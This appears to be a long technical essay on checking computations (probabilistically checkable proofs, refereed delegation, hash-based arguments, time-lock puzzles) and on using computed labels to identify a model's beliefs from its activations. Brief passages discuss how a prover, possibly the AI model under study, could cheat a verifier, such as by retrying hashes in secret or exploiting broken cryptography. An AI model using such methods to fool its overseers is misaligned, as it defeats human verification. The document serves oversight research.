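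Sampling works when a few errors can't change the result. Suppose one candidate has 550,000 votes and the other 450,000. To reverse the outcome, someone would have to misrecord more than 50,000 ballots, or 5%, and comparing 90 random ballots with the record would reveal at least one error with 99% probability. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation robust if it tolerates errors in this way, which most programs don't. They use the idea to spot-check human judgements.

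### Making one error show up everywhere

The prover can instead rewrite the log so that a single wrong step changes almost all of it. Suppose a program starts with a number and squares it 999 times, working modulo the prime 1,000,003, so its log contains 1,000 values. Exactly one polynomial P of degree at most 999 takes these values at x = 1, 2, ..., 1,000. The prover tabulates P at all 1,000,003 possible inputs. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at at most 999 inputs, so changing one value in the log changes more than 99.9% of the table.

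The verifier also has to test whether the steps are correct. Each value should be the square of the one before, so P(x + 1) − P(x)² should be zero for every x from 1 to 999. A polynomial that is zero at all those points is a multiple of

Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)...(x − 999)

The prover therefore supplies a second table, for the polynomial Q that results from dividing by Z. The verifier picks a random x and checks that

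P(x + 1) − P(x)² = Q(x)Z(x)

If even one step is wrong, the left side is not a multiple of Z, so the two sides are different polynomials for every choice of Q. Their degree is at most 1,998, and they agree at fewer than 0.2% of inputs. The verifier reads three table entries and catches a single wrong step with probability above 99.8%. Checking one random step of the original log would catch it with probability 0.1%.

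The verifier also has to check the first and last values in a similar way, and practical designs number the steps so that Z is quick to compute. The prover might also fill the tables with numbers that don't come from any low-degree polynomial. The verifier rules this out with a further test, by asking the prover for some extra tables and reading only a few more entries.

A probabilistically checkable proof is one that a verifier can test by reading a few random places. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, showed how to put any computation log or formal proof into this form. For any ε above zero, converting a proof of length N takes time of about N^(1+ε), and checking the result takes time that grows only as a power of log N. They imagined one reliable personal computer supervising many supercomputers with untested hardware and software.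 The question itself must also be in an error-correcting code, because a verifier that reads only a few places would not notice a single changed digit in the question. The PCP theorem, which Arora, Safra and others proved soon afterwards, shows that for any claim in NP, the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is.

In principle, a solver could convert the 200-terabyte refutation of the triples problem into an even longer table, and a verifier could confirm the refutation by reading a tiny part of that table. This works only if the table stays the same while the verifier reads it. If a prover could make up each entry after hearing the question, it could make the equation hold at any single x. The two separated provers described earlier are one way to prevent this.

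### Settling for nearly correct

Some tests don't require rewriting the log, but they guarantee less. In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1998) studied tests that read a small part of a program's output and confirm only that the output is close to correct.

Comparing random pairs of neighbours is a poor way to check whether a program has sorted a billion different numbers from smallest to largest. If the output runs from 500,000,001 to a billion and then from 1 to 500,000,000, only one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, but we would have to delete half of the list to leave the rest sorted.

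A better test is to pick a random entry and look it up by binary search. The checker compares the entry with the middle one, continues in the left half if the entry is smaller or the right half if it is larger, and repeats. In this example the middle entry is a billion, so a search for anything in the second half goes left and fails.

Any two entries that binary search can find must be in the right order, because their searches separate at a middle entry that either lies between them or is one of them. Deleting the entries that the search can't find would therefore leave a sorted list. So if we would have to delete at least 1% of the entries to sort the rest, at least 1% of searches fail, and if we search for 459 randomly chosen entries, at least one search will fail with 99% probability. In a list of a billion entries, these searches read about 14,000. A full check also has to confirm that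 the program did not lose or invent any numbers.

Chen and colleagues use a more general version, interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads a small part of the input and only has to reject inputs far from any correct one. A trusted label has to match what such a test establishes. The binary searches support the statement "at least 99% of these numbers are in order" but not "this list is sorted", because one misplaced number would make the second statement false.

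### Two computers that disagree

If two computers run the same program and at least one is honest, a client can find out which result is right without using polynomials. This method, called refereed delegation, resembles how we followed two features' disagreement to the end of a chess game.

The client needs a short way to compare the computers' memories. A hash function turns data of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash, usually 256 bits long. With a good hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

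Suppose the two computers report different results after a trillion steps. The client asks each for a hash of its memory after half a trillion steps. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half; if not, it began in the first. The client keeps halving the range in this way, and after about 40 questions it has found a single step where the computers agree before it and differ after it. The client carries out that step itself and accepts the result of the computer that did that step correctly.

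*Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) adapts this method to training and running neural networks. When two providers disagree about a training run, the procedure finds the first training step at which their results differ, then the first operation within that step at which they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee has to recompute only that operation.

Rounding makes checking harder because two honest providers can get different results from the same computation. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different graphics cards add long lists of numbers in different orders, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order of these operations on all hardware.

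Refereed delegation saves work for the client but not overall, because two parties have to run the whole program. The two parties also have to be independent. If both run the same faulty software, they will give the same wrong answer, and the client will have no disagreement to investigate.

### Fixing the table with a hash

Hashes also prevent a single prover from changing its table. The prover hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. For a table of about a million entries, this takes 20 rounds of pairing. The prover sends the 32-byte root before it learns which entries the verifier will ask for.

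When the verifier asks for an entry, the prover sends it along with the 20 neighbouring hashes (640 bytes) on the way to the root. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the root it already has. To change an entry after sending the root, the prover would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. Joe Kilian introduced this construction in 1992.

Silvio Micali then removed the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. In his version, the prover computes the verifier's "random" questions by hashing the root, so it can't compute them until it has fixed the table. Anyone can later repeat the calculation to confirm that the prover used the right questions. The root, the requested entries and their neighbouring hashes form one short message, called a succinct non-interactive argument. Cryptographers call it an argument instead of a proof because a prover with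 unlimited computing power could find matching hashes and cheat.

A prover that works alone can also keep trying in secret. It can make small changes to its table and hash it again to get new questions, until it finds a set it can answer. If a false claim passes one time in a million, about a million attempts will probably be enough. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that designers therefore aim to make cheating take about 2¹²⁸ operations. In a live conversation the verifier sees every attempt, so a soundness error of 1/2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, is enough.

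The software that checks an argument can contain mistakes too. OpenVM is a system for proving that an ordinary program ran correctly. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that an AI auditor found that one of OpenVM's libraries accepted a number from the prover without testing it properly. A dishonest prover could have used this to prove false equations in any program that relied on the library. The core proof system was not at fault, and the developers have since fixed the library.

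### What a proof costs

Guan and colleagues measured how long the prover and verifier took on a very simple computation, which looks up many stored yes-or-no answers and reports the majority. Their protocol restores the prover to a saved state before each question instead of using hashes. With 67 million look-ups, the prover took about 60 times as long as the computation itself, and the verifier took about an eighth as long as the computation. With 256 look-ups, the verifier took 7,000 times as long as doing the whole computation would have taken. The verifier began to save time at about seven million look-ups.

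Flock, an argument system that Bünz, Rothblum and Wang published in 2026, took 19.8 seconds on one processor core to prove about a million steps of BLAKE3, a common hash function. Those steps process 67 megabytes of data. A core that hashes a gigabyte per second would hash that data in about a fifteenth of a second, so proving the computation takes about 300 times as long as running it.

Both tests used computations with a simple, repetitive structure. For ordinary programs, some of the best measurements come from Ethereum, a blockchain whose computers all rerun the same transactions. In October 2025, the company Brevis reported that its system could prove 99.6% of Ethereum's blocks in under 12 seconds, using 64 high-end graphics cards. A single ordinary computer can rerun a block in less than a second.

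Proving that a neural network was run correctly also takes a long time. In *ZKPyTorch*, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported taking 150 seconds to prove each token, or piece of a word, that the language model Llama-3 produces. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours, while one graphics card can produce the answer in seconds.

With overheads like these, researchers who have a trusted computer should usually run the program themselves. Even if each of the 119 labels for choosing among eight candidate features came from a different trillion-step program, one processor could run all the programs in 33 hours.

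A proof is more useful when someone else has already done the computing, especially if many people want to check the result or none of them has a large enough machine. In the triples problem, checking the refutation takes 16,000 processor hours. A succinct argument that the refutation passes would take about a million hours to produce, assuming this takes 60 times as long as the check, which is optimistic for such a complicated program. Anyone could then verify the argument quickly. Without it, each person needs 29,000 hours to rebuild the refutation from the compressed file and check it, so the argument would save processor time overall if more than about 33 people wanted to check.

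### How the Mersenne prime search dropped its second runs

Proofs can take much less work when the computation has the right structure. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) is a volunteer project that looks for primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1. Its main test starts with 3 and squares it p times modulo 2ᵖ − 1. If 2ᵖ − 1 is prime, the result must be 9. For p = 11, the result is 929, so 2,047 is not prime (it equals 23 × 89). A result of 9 shows only that the number is probably prime, so GIMPS then runs a different test to make sure.

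The prime that GIMPS announced in October 2024 has p = 136,279,841, so the test takes 136 million squarings of numbers with up to 41 million digits. One hardware fault ruins the result, and a wrong remainder looks as random as the right one. GIMPS used to have a second volunteer repeat each test, then compared the remainders. Since 2020, its software has been able to produce a proof instead, based on a protocol that Krzysztof Pietrzak published in 2018.

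For example, when p = 11, the first eight squarings modulo 2,047 turn 3 into 1,545, passing through 358 after four. The prover reports 358 as the midpoint, which splits its claim into two shorter ones, that four squarings turn 3 into 358 and that four squarings turn 358 into 1,545. The verifier merges these claims into one with a random exponent, say 2. If both are true, four squarings must also turn 3² × 358 into 358² × 1,545. These products are 1,175 and 929 modulo 2,047. The verifier squares 1,175 four times and gets 947, 223, 601 and 929, as required.

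This check took four squarings instead of eight, plus a little multiplication. When the exponent comes from a large range, the merged claim is almost always false if either shorter claim is false. A few special errors, such as a changed sign, are more likely to pass. The two parties can then halve the merged claim again. For the 2024 prime, eight halvings would leave a second volunteer's computer with about 532,000 squarings, or 0.4% of the original work. The prover needs little extra time because it can save the necessary values during the original run.

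These tests could also supply trusted labels for statements such as "the final remainder is odd", which nobody knows a quick way to predict. "2ᵖ − 1 is not prime" would be a worse choice, because nearly all the numbers that GIMPS tests turn out not to be prime, so a feature that tracks human guesses would usually be right.

### What the 2026 results on hard problems change

Succinct arguments are safe only while certain problems remain too hard for the prover. In October 2026, AI models refuted a well-known conjecture about hard problems, and the result soon led to a new attack on another problem that many arguments rely on.

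The conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that any method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution when each clause contains at most three terms. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gave a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The method also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the proof has a computer-checked version in Lean. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*).

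Neither result has made practical puzzles easier so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result still removes the basis for many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem has no fast solution".

A faster way to count solutions does not affect the soundness of Freivalds's test or sumcheck, because both rely on the verifier's random choices and work against a prover with unlimited computing power. In theory it even helps an honest prover, who can use it to compute the messages in sumcheck faster.

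The attack concerns elliptic curves, which give a way of adding points. Adding k copies of a point G gives the point kG, and recovering k from G and kG is the discrete logarithm problem. On the common 256-bit curves, the best general methods needed about 2¹²⁸ operations. At the end of October, Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum used the refutation of the hypothesis to find a method with an expected running time of 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), where b is the number of bits. According to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, their paper gives no concrete running time for a 256-bit curve.

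The formula alone gives little information about curves of that size. With logarithms to base 2, the divisor (log b)^(1/4) is only about 1.7 for 256 bits, and doubling it would take a curve of 2¹²⁸ bits. At realistic sizes, the constant hidden in the O matters far more than this divisor.

There are signs of a more practical attack. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to switch to newer cryptography immediately, after AI companies privately disclosed recent discoveries to the government. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the agency's list of algorithms to replace that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already favoured the same alternatives. A joint government statement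 says there is no "immediate and widespread threat".

Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports a rumour that a new algorithm reduces the work of attacking a 256-bit curve from 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁸⁵ operations. Cook estimates that an attack would then cost around $100 million. Tornado Cash, a private payment service, uses succinct arguments over a 254-bit elliptic curve to decide who may withdraw money. On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation advised Tornado Cash users to withdraw theirs. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation considers the underlying cryptography vulnerable to today's computers.

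Many arguments of this type depend on a secret number. During setup, someone chooses the number, publishes points on the curve computed from it, and then destroys it. Anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can recover the number and use it to produce convincing proofs of false statements. Arguments that rely only on hashes have no such secret.

| Method | What soundness depends on | Effect of the 2026 results |
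|---|---|---|
| Freivalds's test, sumcheck and spot-checkers | The verifier's random choices | None |
| Probabilistically checkable proofs | Random choices and a table that cannot change | None |
| Refereed delegation | One honest computer and a secure hash function | None known |
| Hash-based succinct arguments | A secure hash function | None known |
| Succinct arguments over elliptic curves | The difficulty of discrete logarithms | False proofs may be feasible on curves of about 256 bits |

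When the goal is trusted labels, the prover may be the model under study. AI models are now finding attacks that cryptographers had missed, so an argument safe against every publicly known attack may not be safe against such a prover. Guan and colleagues cite the October results as a reason to oversee AI models with proofs that need no cryptography.

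## What is gained by running a costly computation after the question is asked?

Researchers who don't want to trust a prover can compute the answer themselves, as long as some program can settle the question. The order of the steps matters:

1. After the model's training has ended, they draw a question at random from a large family.
2. They show the model the statement, record its activations and calculate every candidate feature.
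3. They run the program that settles the question and compare its result with the recorded features.

For example, a random number generator could choose the masses and orbits of three planets. The statement is that no two of them come close enough to disrupt each other's orbits while the innermost planet goes round its star a billion times. Nobody knows a formula for this, so a computer has to simulate the planets' motion in small steps. When the model is given the statement, nobody has worked out the answer, so it is not in the model's training data.

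A simulation can show that a statement is true or that it is false, and both results are equally trustworthy. True and false statements can therefore have the same wording and differ only in their numbers, which is rarely possible with certificates. Every question also gets a label, even if a prover couldn't have settled it, so the labels aren't limited to statements the model can justify.

Recording the features before the run guards against self-deception, because researchers who already knew the results might keep only the questions that suited their favourite feature. Researchers can also publish a hash of the recorded values before starting the computation, so that others can check that nobody changed them.

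### What a thousand processor-hours buys

Tamayo, Cranmer and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the long-term stability of compact multiplanet systems*, report that simulating a billion orbits takes about seven hours on one processor core. At one label per simulation, a thousand processor-hours produces about 143 labels. Choosing among eight candidate features took at most 119 labels when 5% of the labels were wrong. Producing that many takes up to 833 processor-hours, or a little over eight hours on 100 cores.

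Other families of questions need very different amounts of computation. A thousand hours is enough to run a trillion-step program 3,600 times at a billion steps a second, but it would complete less than 3% of the search needed for a single answer to the triples problem.

Calculating the features takes far less time than the simulation, so researchers need to simulate only the systems on which the candidates disagree.

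Both answers should also come up often in the family of questions, whereas "2ᵖ − 1 is not prime" is nearly always true. Tamayo and colleagues chose the ranges for one of their sets so that about 40% of the systems were stable.

### Where computed labels go wrong

Planetary systems are chaotic, so tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. To measure this effect, Tamayo and colleagues ran each system in their training set again, with the starting conditions shifted by about one part in a hundred billion. For systems that break up within a billion orbits, the break-up time typically varies by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. If a system's typical lifetime is close to a billion orbits, its label is therefore close to random.

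Rounding has the same effect as a small shift. In *SPOCK 2.0*, Thadhani, Ba and colleagues (2025) note that a newer version of the simulation software gives different trajectories and break-up times from the same starting conditions. They regard the old and new results as equally valid samples of the chaotic motion.

Researchers could remove the ambiguity by asking what a particular version of the program will report on a particular machine. That question has one answer, but in borderline cases the answer depends on rounding errors that no model could reasonably be expected to predict. It is better to run each system twice with slightly different starting conditions and discard the system if the results disagree. This doubles the time per system to 14 hours, so a thousand hours yields at most 71 labels.

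More precise arithmetic can also help, up to a point. *Newton vs the machine* (Breen, Foley and colleagues, 2019) studied three bodies that attract each other by gravity, reducing the error tolerance and keeping more digits until each solution converged. In its tests, small differences typically grew by a factor of about 3.7 per time unit, which is roughly the time a body takes to cross the system. At that rate, an error in the sixteenth decimal place would become as large as the system after about 28 time units. Keeping 32 decimal places would postpone this only to about 57.

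Calculations with whole numbers have no rounding errors, but they still need a second run or a proof to catch hardware faults, as in the Mersenne prime search. Occasional random faults do little harm, though, because the budget of 119 labels allows 5% of them to be wrong.

Programming mistakes are more worrying because the errors they cause can all be in the same direction. Thadhani and colleagues found that the original code had missed some ejections and so labelled 124 systems as stable when they had lost a planet. That was under 1% of the data, but a feature that tracked the faulty program's output would have matched all 124 wrong labels. They also found accidental duplicates, about 10% of the systems in the main set. As a result, some systems appeared in both the training and the test data, which made the classifier look slightly better than it was.

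Finally, a simulation can solve its equations correctly and still be wrong about the world. Tamayo and colleagues used Newton's law of gravity and treated each planet as a point. *The true masses of radial-velocity exoplanets constrained by stability* (2026) points out that effects of general relativity can make a compact system either more or less stable, so a real system might be stable even though the simulation labeled it unstable. The statement should therefore spell out the equations and be about the simulated planets, because the program establishes only how those planets behave under those equations.

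### When nobody can know the result early

These labels can distinguish a model's beliefs from human guesses only if the model has some idea of the answer before the program runs. The proof that P and EXP differ rules out a shortcut that works for every long computation, and some systems may have no shortcut at all. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to know its state after n steps is to carry out all n steps, and tries to make this definition more rigorous.

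The standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a simple rule. In Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1. It becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are the same, or if only its left neighbour is 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. A single 1 surrounded by zeros develops like this:

1 → 11 → 111 → 1101 → 11111 → 110001

Rule 110 can carry out any computation if someone chooses the right starting row, so a general method for jumping ahead to a distant row would also jump ahead in any other program. Some questions about this pattern are still easy to answer. For example, its leftmost and rightmost cells are 1 in every row because the cells beyond them are all 0.

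Questions about averages or large groups of cells can be easier too. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped neighbouring cells into larger ones and looked for a rule that predicts the larger cells directly. They succeeded for at least one automaton that is irreducible cell by cell. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that this works for almost all cellular automata at a large enough scale, because the large-scale behaviour must be very simple. Asking for less detail may therefore make the answer predictable, but people may then be able to predict it too.

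A language model has a further limit, because its activations come from a fixed number of layers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) summarises proofs that a single pass through such a network can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, using gates that can take a majority vote. Predicting many cellular automata, or many bodies moving under Newton's laws, is at least as hard as every other problem in P. So if some problems in P need long chains of steps, as most theorists believe, no single pass can solve these prediction problems in general.

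Written reasoning gives a model more steps, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has roughly a million layer-by-layer steps, which is still only a millionth of the steps in a trillion-step program. Researchers could record activations after the reasoning instead of before it. However, the reasoning may already contain a conclusion, and a candidate feature might track that conclusion instead of the model's belief.

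Liu and colleagues stress that the theory concerns the worst case. Many individual instances may have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough in practice. So we can't infer from the theory whether a model will do better than chance on a given family of questions.

At the far extreme are puzzles that people designed to have no shortcut. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen time had passed. The solver gets a number n, the product of two secret primes, and has to start with 2 and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. For n = 253 and t = 10, the remainders are

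4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors barely help. Rivest (2019) illustrates this in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months.

Whoever set the puzzle has a shortcut, because they know the primes, 11 and 23. Powers of 2 modulo 253 repeat every 10 × 22 = 220 steps. Ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 144 when divided by 220, so the answer is also 2¹⁴⁴, which is 71 modulo 253. The shortcut saves little work for ten squarings, but it takes hardly any longer for trillions.

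In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle that requires about 80 trillion squarings to solve. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it after three and a half years of computing at about 700,000 squarings a second. He finished 15 years earlier than expected by the puzzle's designers, who had to guess how fast computers would become.

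If the model can't factor n, a question such as "is the final remainder odd?" makes a good control, though it can't help researchers choose between features. Researchers who choose the primes can calculate the labels with little computation, and if some feature is right much more than half the time, the answers have probably leaked.

### Orbits that a program can learn to predict

Planetary systems are more promising. Tamayo and colleagues built a classifier called SPOCK that estimates whether a system will last a billion orbits. It simulates only the first 10,000 orbits and takes ten measurements, such as how chaotic the motion is and how strongly the planets' orbital periods interact. It then passes these to decision trees trained on about 100,000 full simulations. This is up to 100,000 times faster than simulating all the orbits.

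They compared it with earlier methods on 25,000 random systems, setting each method's threshold so that it wrongly called 10% of the unstable systems stable. Since about 40% of the systems were stable, we can convert their results into overall accuracy:

| Method | Stable systems it recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "unstable" | 0% | 60% |
| Spacing between the planets | 39% | 70% |
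| A standard measure of chaos, from a short simulation | 87% | 89% |
| SPOCK | 94% | 92% |
| A second full simulation, slightly shifted | 99.8% | About 94% at this threshold |

SPOCK shows that the outcome is partly predictable long before the simulation ends. *Carving Out the Inner Edge of the Period Ratio Distribution* (2025) estimates that its experiments would have taken almost 3 million processor-hours with full simulations, compared with about 50 using SPOCK.

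SPOCK is not a language model, though, and it uses data from the first 10,000 orbits of each simulation. A language model given only the masses and starting orbits would have to predict what happens during that period too. Researchers could make the task fairer by including SPOCK's ten measurements in the question.

High accuracy on one set of planetary systems doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another. For Kepler-307, a real system whose orbits astronomers had measured precisely, SPOCK classified 87% of the unstable configurations as stable. The measurements had narrowed the possible orbits so much that SPOCK could barely distinguish those that remained. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy on the kind of question they plan to label.

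Breen and colleagues obtained a similar result for three bodies, with no simulation at prediction time. Their network has ten hidden layers. Given a time and the starting position of one body, it returns the positions of all three at that time (the third follows from symmetry). Producing 10,000 precise solutions for training and validation took over ten days of computer time, or about a minute and a half each. The network produces a prediction in about a millisecond, on average 100,000 times faster than the precise method, with a typical error of at most a tenth of the system's starting size.

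The set-up was very restricted, with equal masses that start at rest in a plane, and the best network covered only about four time units. Within those limits, a network of fixed depth can approximate solutions to a problem that seems to need step-by-step computation in general. It would usually be able to answer a yes-no question such as "is the first body left of the centre at time 3.8?", except when the body is close to the centre line.

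### Chess endgames with exact answers

Chess endgames allow a direct comparison with people. A tablebase lists the best possible result from every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Programs build it by starting from checkmates and working backwards to the positions that lead to them. This takes an enormous amount of computation, but it covers all the positions at once, and afterwards labelling a position takes only a look-up.

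Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to check millions of human moves in positions with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. If b is the fraction of legal moves that are blunders, the following formula fits the rate at which people make them:

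b/(c − (c − 1)b)

Here c measures how strongly players favour sound moves over blunders. It was about 15 for amateurs in fast online games and about 100 for top players in tournaments. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. When nine moves in ten are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

Neural networks can also choose moves without looking ahead. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested Leela's network without any search in endgames with three to five pieces. The network's move gave up the win in 1.32% of the won positions and the draw in 1.07% of the drawn ones. The rate varied with the type of endgame, from 3.4% of the wins with a bishop and a knight against a pawn to only 0.2% with a rook against a rook. These rates aren't directly comparable with the human ones, because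 the positions came from a systematic list instead of real games.

Much of this skill comes from training. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared an early version of a Leela network with a much later one. In positions with a king and pawn on each side, the early network made a mistake 10% of the time and the later one 0.4%. Letting the later network examine 400 continuations reduced its error rate to about 0.01%. Both studies measured whether the network chose a sound move, which is not quite the same as whether it represents the position as won.

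Labels from ready-made tablebases are public, so a model might have seen some of them in training. New tables avoid this problem. Lichess' *Op1* describes a 63-tebibyte table for eight-piece positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path. No complete eight-piece table is expected, because there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions, but some nine-piece positions with two such pairs of pawns are fairly easy to compute. In a 2012 game between Magnus Carlsen and Levon Aronian, White was winning in a nine-piece position of this kind, but both players and a commentator missed some of the details.

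General language models are much weaker at chess than specialised networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that evaluations by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from those of the engine Stockfish by more than three pawns on average. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rates its own chess-trained language model, Queen, at 2697, which is over 600 points above Sol and over 450 above Gemini, both newer general-purpose models. Queen is still weaker than the chess network Leela, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

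*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a 270-million-parameter transformer that, without search, reached a rating of 2895 on Lichess and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. A lack of layers alone therefore doesn't explain weak play, so a chess network may be a better first subject than a general language model for testing ways to find beliefs in activations. However, a chess network has no human-style answers to imitate unless someone trains it to produce them.

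### Predicting what a program will print

Programs are a more natural subject for general language models, and getting a label usually takes only one run. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, gave models the source code and input of 400 test cases and asked for the output, without letting them run anything. Each case had a short and a long version, with the same code but different input. Other questions asked for the values of certain variables partway through the long run or just after a chosen loop. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave these percentages of correct answers:

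| Task | With reasoning | With reasoning off or minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the short run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Output of the long run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables during the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

Blind guessing would almost never produce the exact output, so even 33% shows that the model often has some information about the result with little or no written reasoning. Across all models' matched answers on Python programs, 528 were right for the short run and wrong for the long one, and 147 were the reverse. Chen and colleagues caution that the longer inputs also change the numbers and the path through the code, so length may not be the only cause.

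One of their cases shows how a model could avoid simulating every step. The program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates two counters and a running total after each character. For the string "01" repeated 501 times, it goes through its loop 1,002 times and prints 251,502. Working through the first few repetitions by hand gives totals of 2, 6, 12 and 20, which are 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5. The same pattern gives 501 × 502 = 251,502 for 501 repetitions. A random string of the same length has no such pattern, so it would be a better test of whether a model can follow the program, but a worse source of questions if the model can't.

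Some programs were too hard for every model, such as a routine that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. Chen and colleagues included 30 inputs to this routine and asked 120 questions about it. The best model answered 6 correctly, and the others got none right. Labels for these questions would be perfectly reliable but almost useless for finding what a model believes.

A correct prediction may also come from familiarity with similar programs. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) gave open-source coding models the formal rules of a programming language and asked whether programs were valid under them. The models relied more on what they had learned in training than on the rules they were given, and did especially badly when the researchers changed the rules. Changing the rules could help to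 separate two candidate features, "what this program does" and "what programs like this usually do". Both fit ordinary programs, but they differ when, for example, the question redefines a symbol.

Chen and colleagues report no human scores. A patient person with paper could follow a thousand simple steps, so people may also be able to trace the programs that models can. Models would make more mistakes on programs too long for a person to trace.

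### Finding questions that are neither hopeless nor obvious

Useful questions therefore lie in a band. They take enough computation that unaided people can't answer them, but they have enough structure for the model to do better than chance. The label must also be affordable. The families above differ in where they meet these conditions:

| Question | Price of a label | Learned predictor | Comparison |
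|---|---|---|---|
| Will three planets last a billion orbits? | 7 processor-hours | 92% correct | 70% from the planets' spacing, 60% from always answering "no" |
| Where will three bodies be after four time units? | About 1.5 minutes | Typical error of at most a tenth of the system's size | No human figures |
| Which move preserves the result of a chess endgame? | A look-up in a finished table | About 99% correct | Human errors range from about 1% to 38% in the examples above |
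| What will a program print after a long run? | One run | 77% correct with reasoning, 33% with little or none | Close to 0% from guessing |
| Is the answer to a time-lock puzzle odd? | Years, or almost nothing for the setter | 50% correct | 50% from guessing |

To find the band for a model, researchers can start with a family of questions whose difficulty they can adjust, for instance by changing the number of steps. They compute a trial set of labels and compare the model's accuracy with the base rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. If the base rate is 60%, a model that always gives the more common answer would get at least 70 out of 100 questions right about 2.5% of the time. A score of 65 would therefore be weak evidence that the model knows more than that, while 80 would be strong evidence. The researchers make the questions easier if the score is close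 to the base rate, and harder if people also do well.

The model doesn't have to be nearly perfect, but the price rises steeply as its accuracy falls towards chance. Suppose one feature tracks the model's belief and another tracks human guesses, which are right half the time. If their errors are unrelated, the belief is right on the same fraction of their disagreements as of all questions. We can then use the earlier formula for two candidates, treating the model's mistakes like wrong labels:

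| Accuracy of the model's belief | Labels needed for 99% confidence | Processor-hours at 7 per label |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26 | 182 |
| 60% | 231 | 1,617 |
| 52% | 5,757 | 40,299 |

People who know a useful rule are harder to tell apart from the model than people who guess. Suppose the model's belief were 92% accurate, like SPOCK, and a simulated expert used the spacing rule, which is 70% accurate. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about a third of the systems, and the belief would be right in 83% of those cases. About 21 labels, or 147 processor-hours, would then be enough to tell them apart. In practice, both would probably be wrong about many of the same systems, which would change these numbers.

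Researchers look at the model's activations because they may contain information that its answers leave out. To test this, researchers could fit a probe to the activations using some of the computed labels, then test it on the rest. But the probe might learn to do part of the calculation itself, for example by reading the planets' distances from the activations and comparing them. Researchers can check for this by fitting an equally simple classifier to the numbers in the question. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence that the model had computed the answer.

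A candidate feature can cause the same confusion. One that tracks the spacing between planets would beat the base rate on questions about orbits but not on questions about chess or computer programs. Researchers should therefore draw questions from several unrelated families and keep only candidates that beat the base rate in each family where the model has shown some knowledge.

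## What happens when a step of the question needs human judgement?

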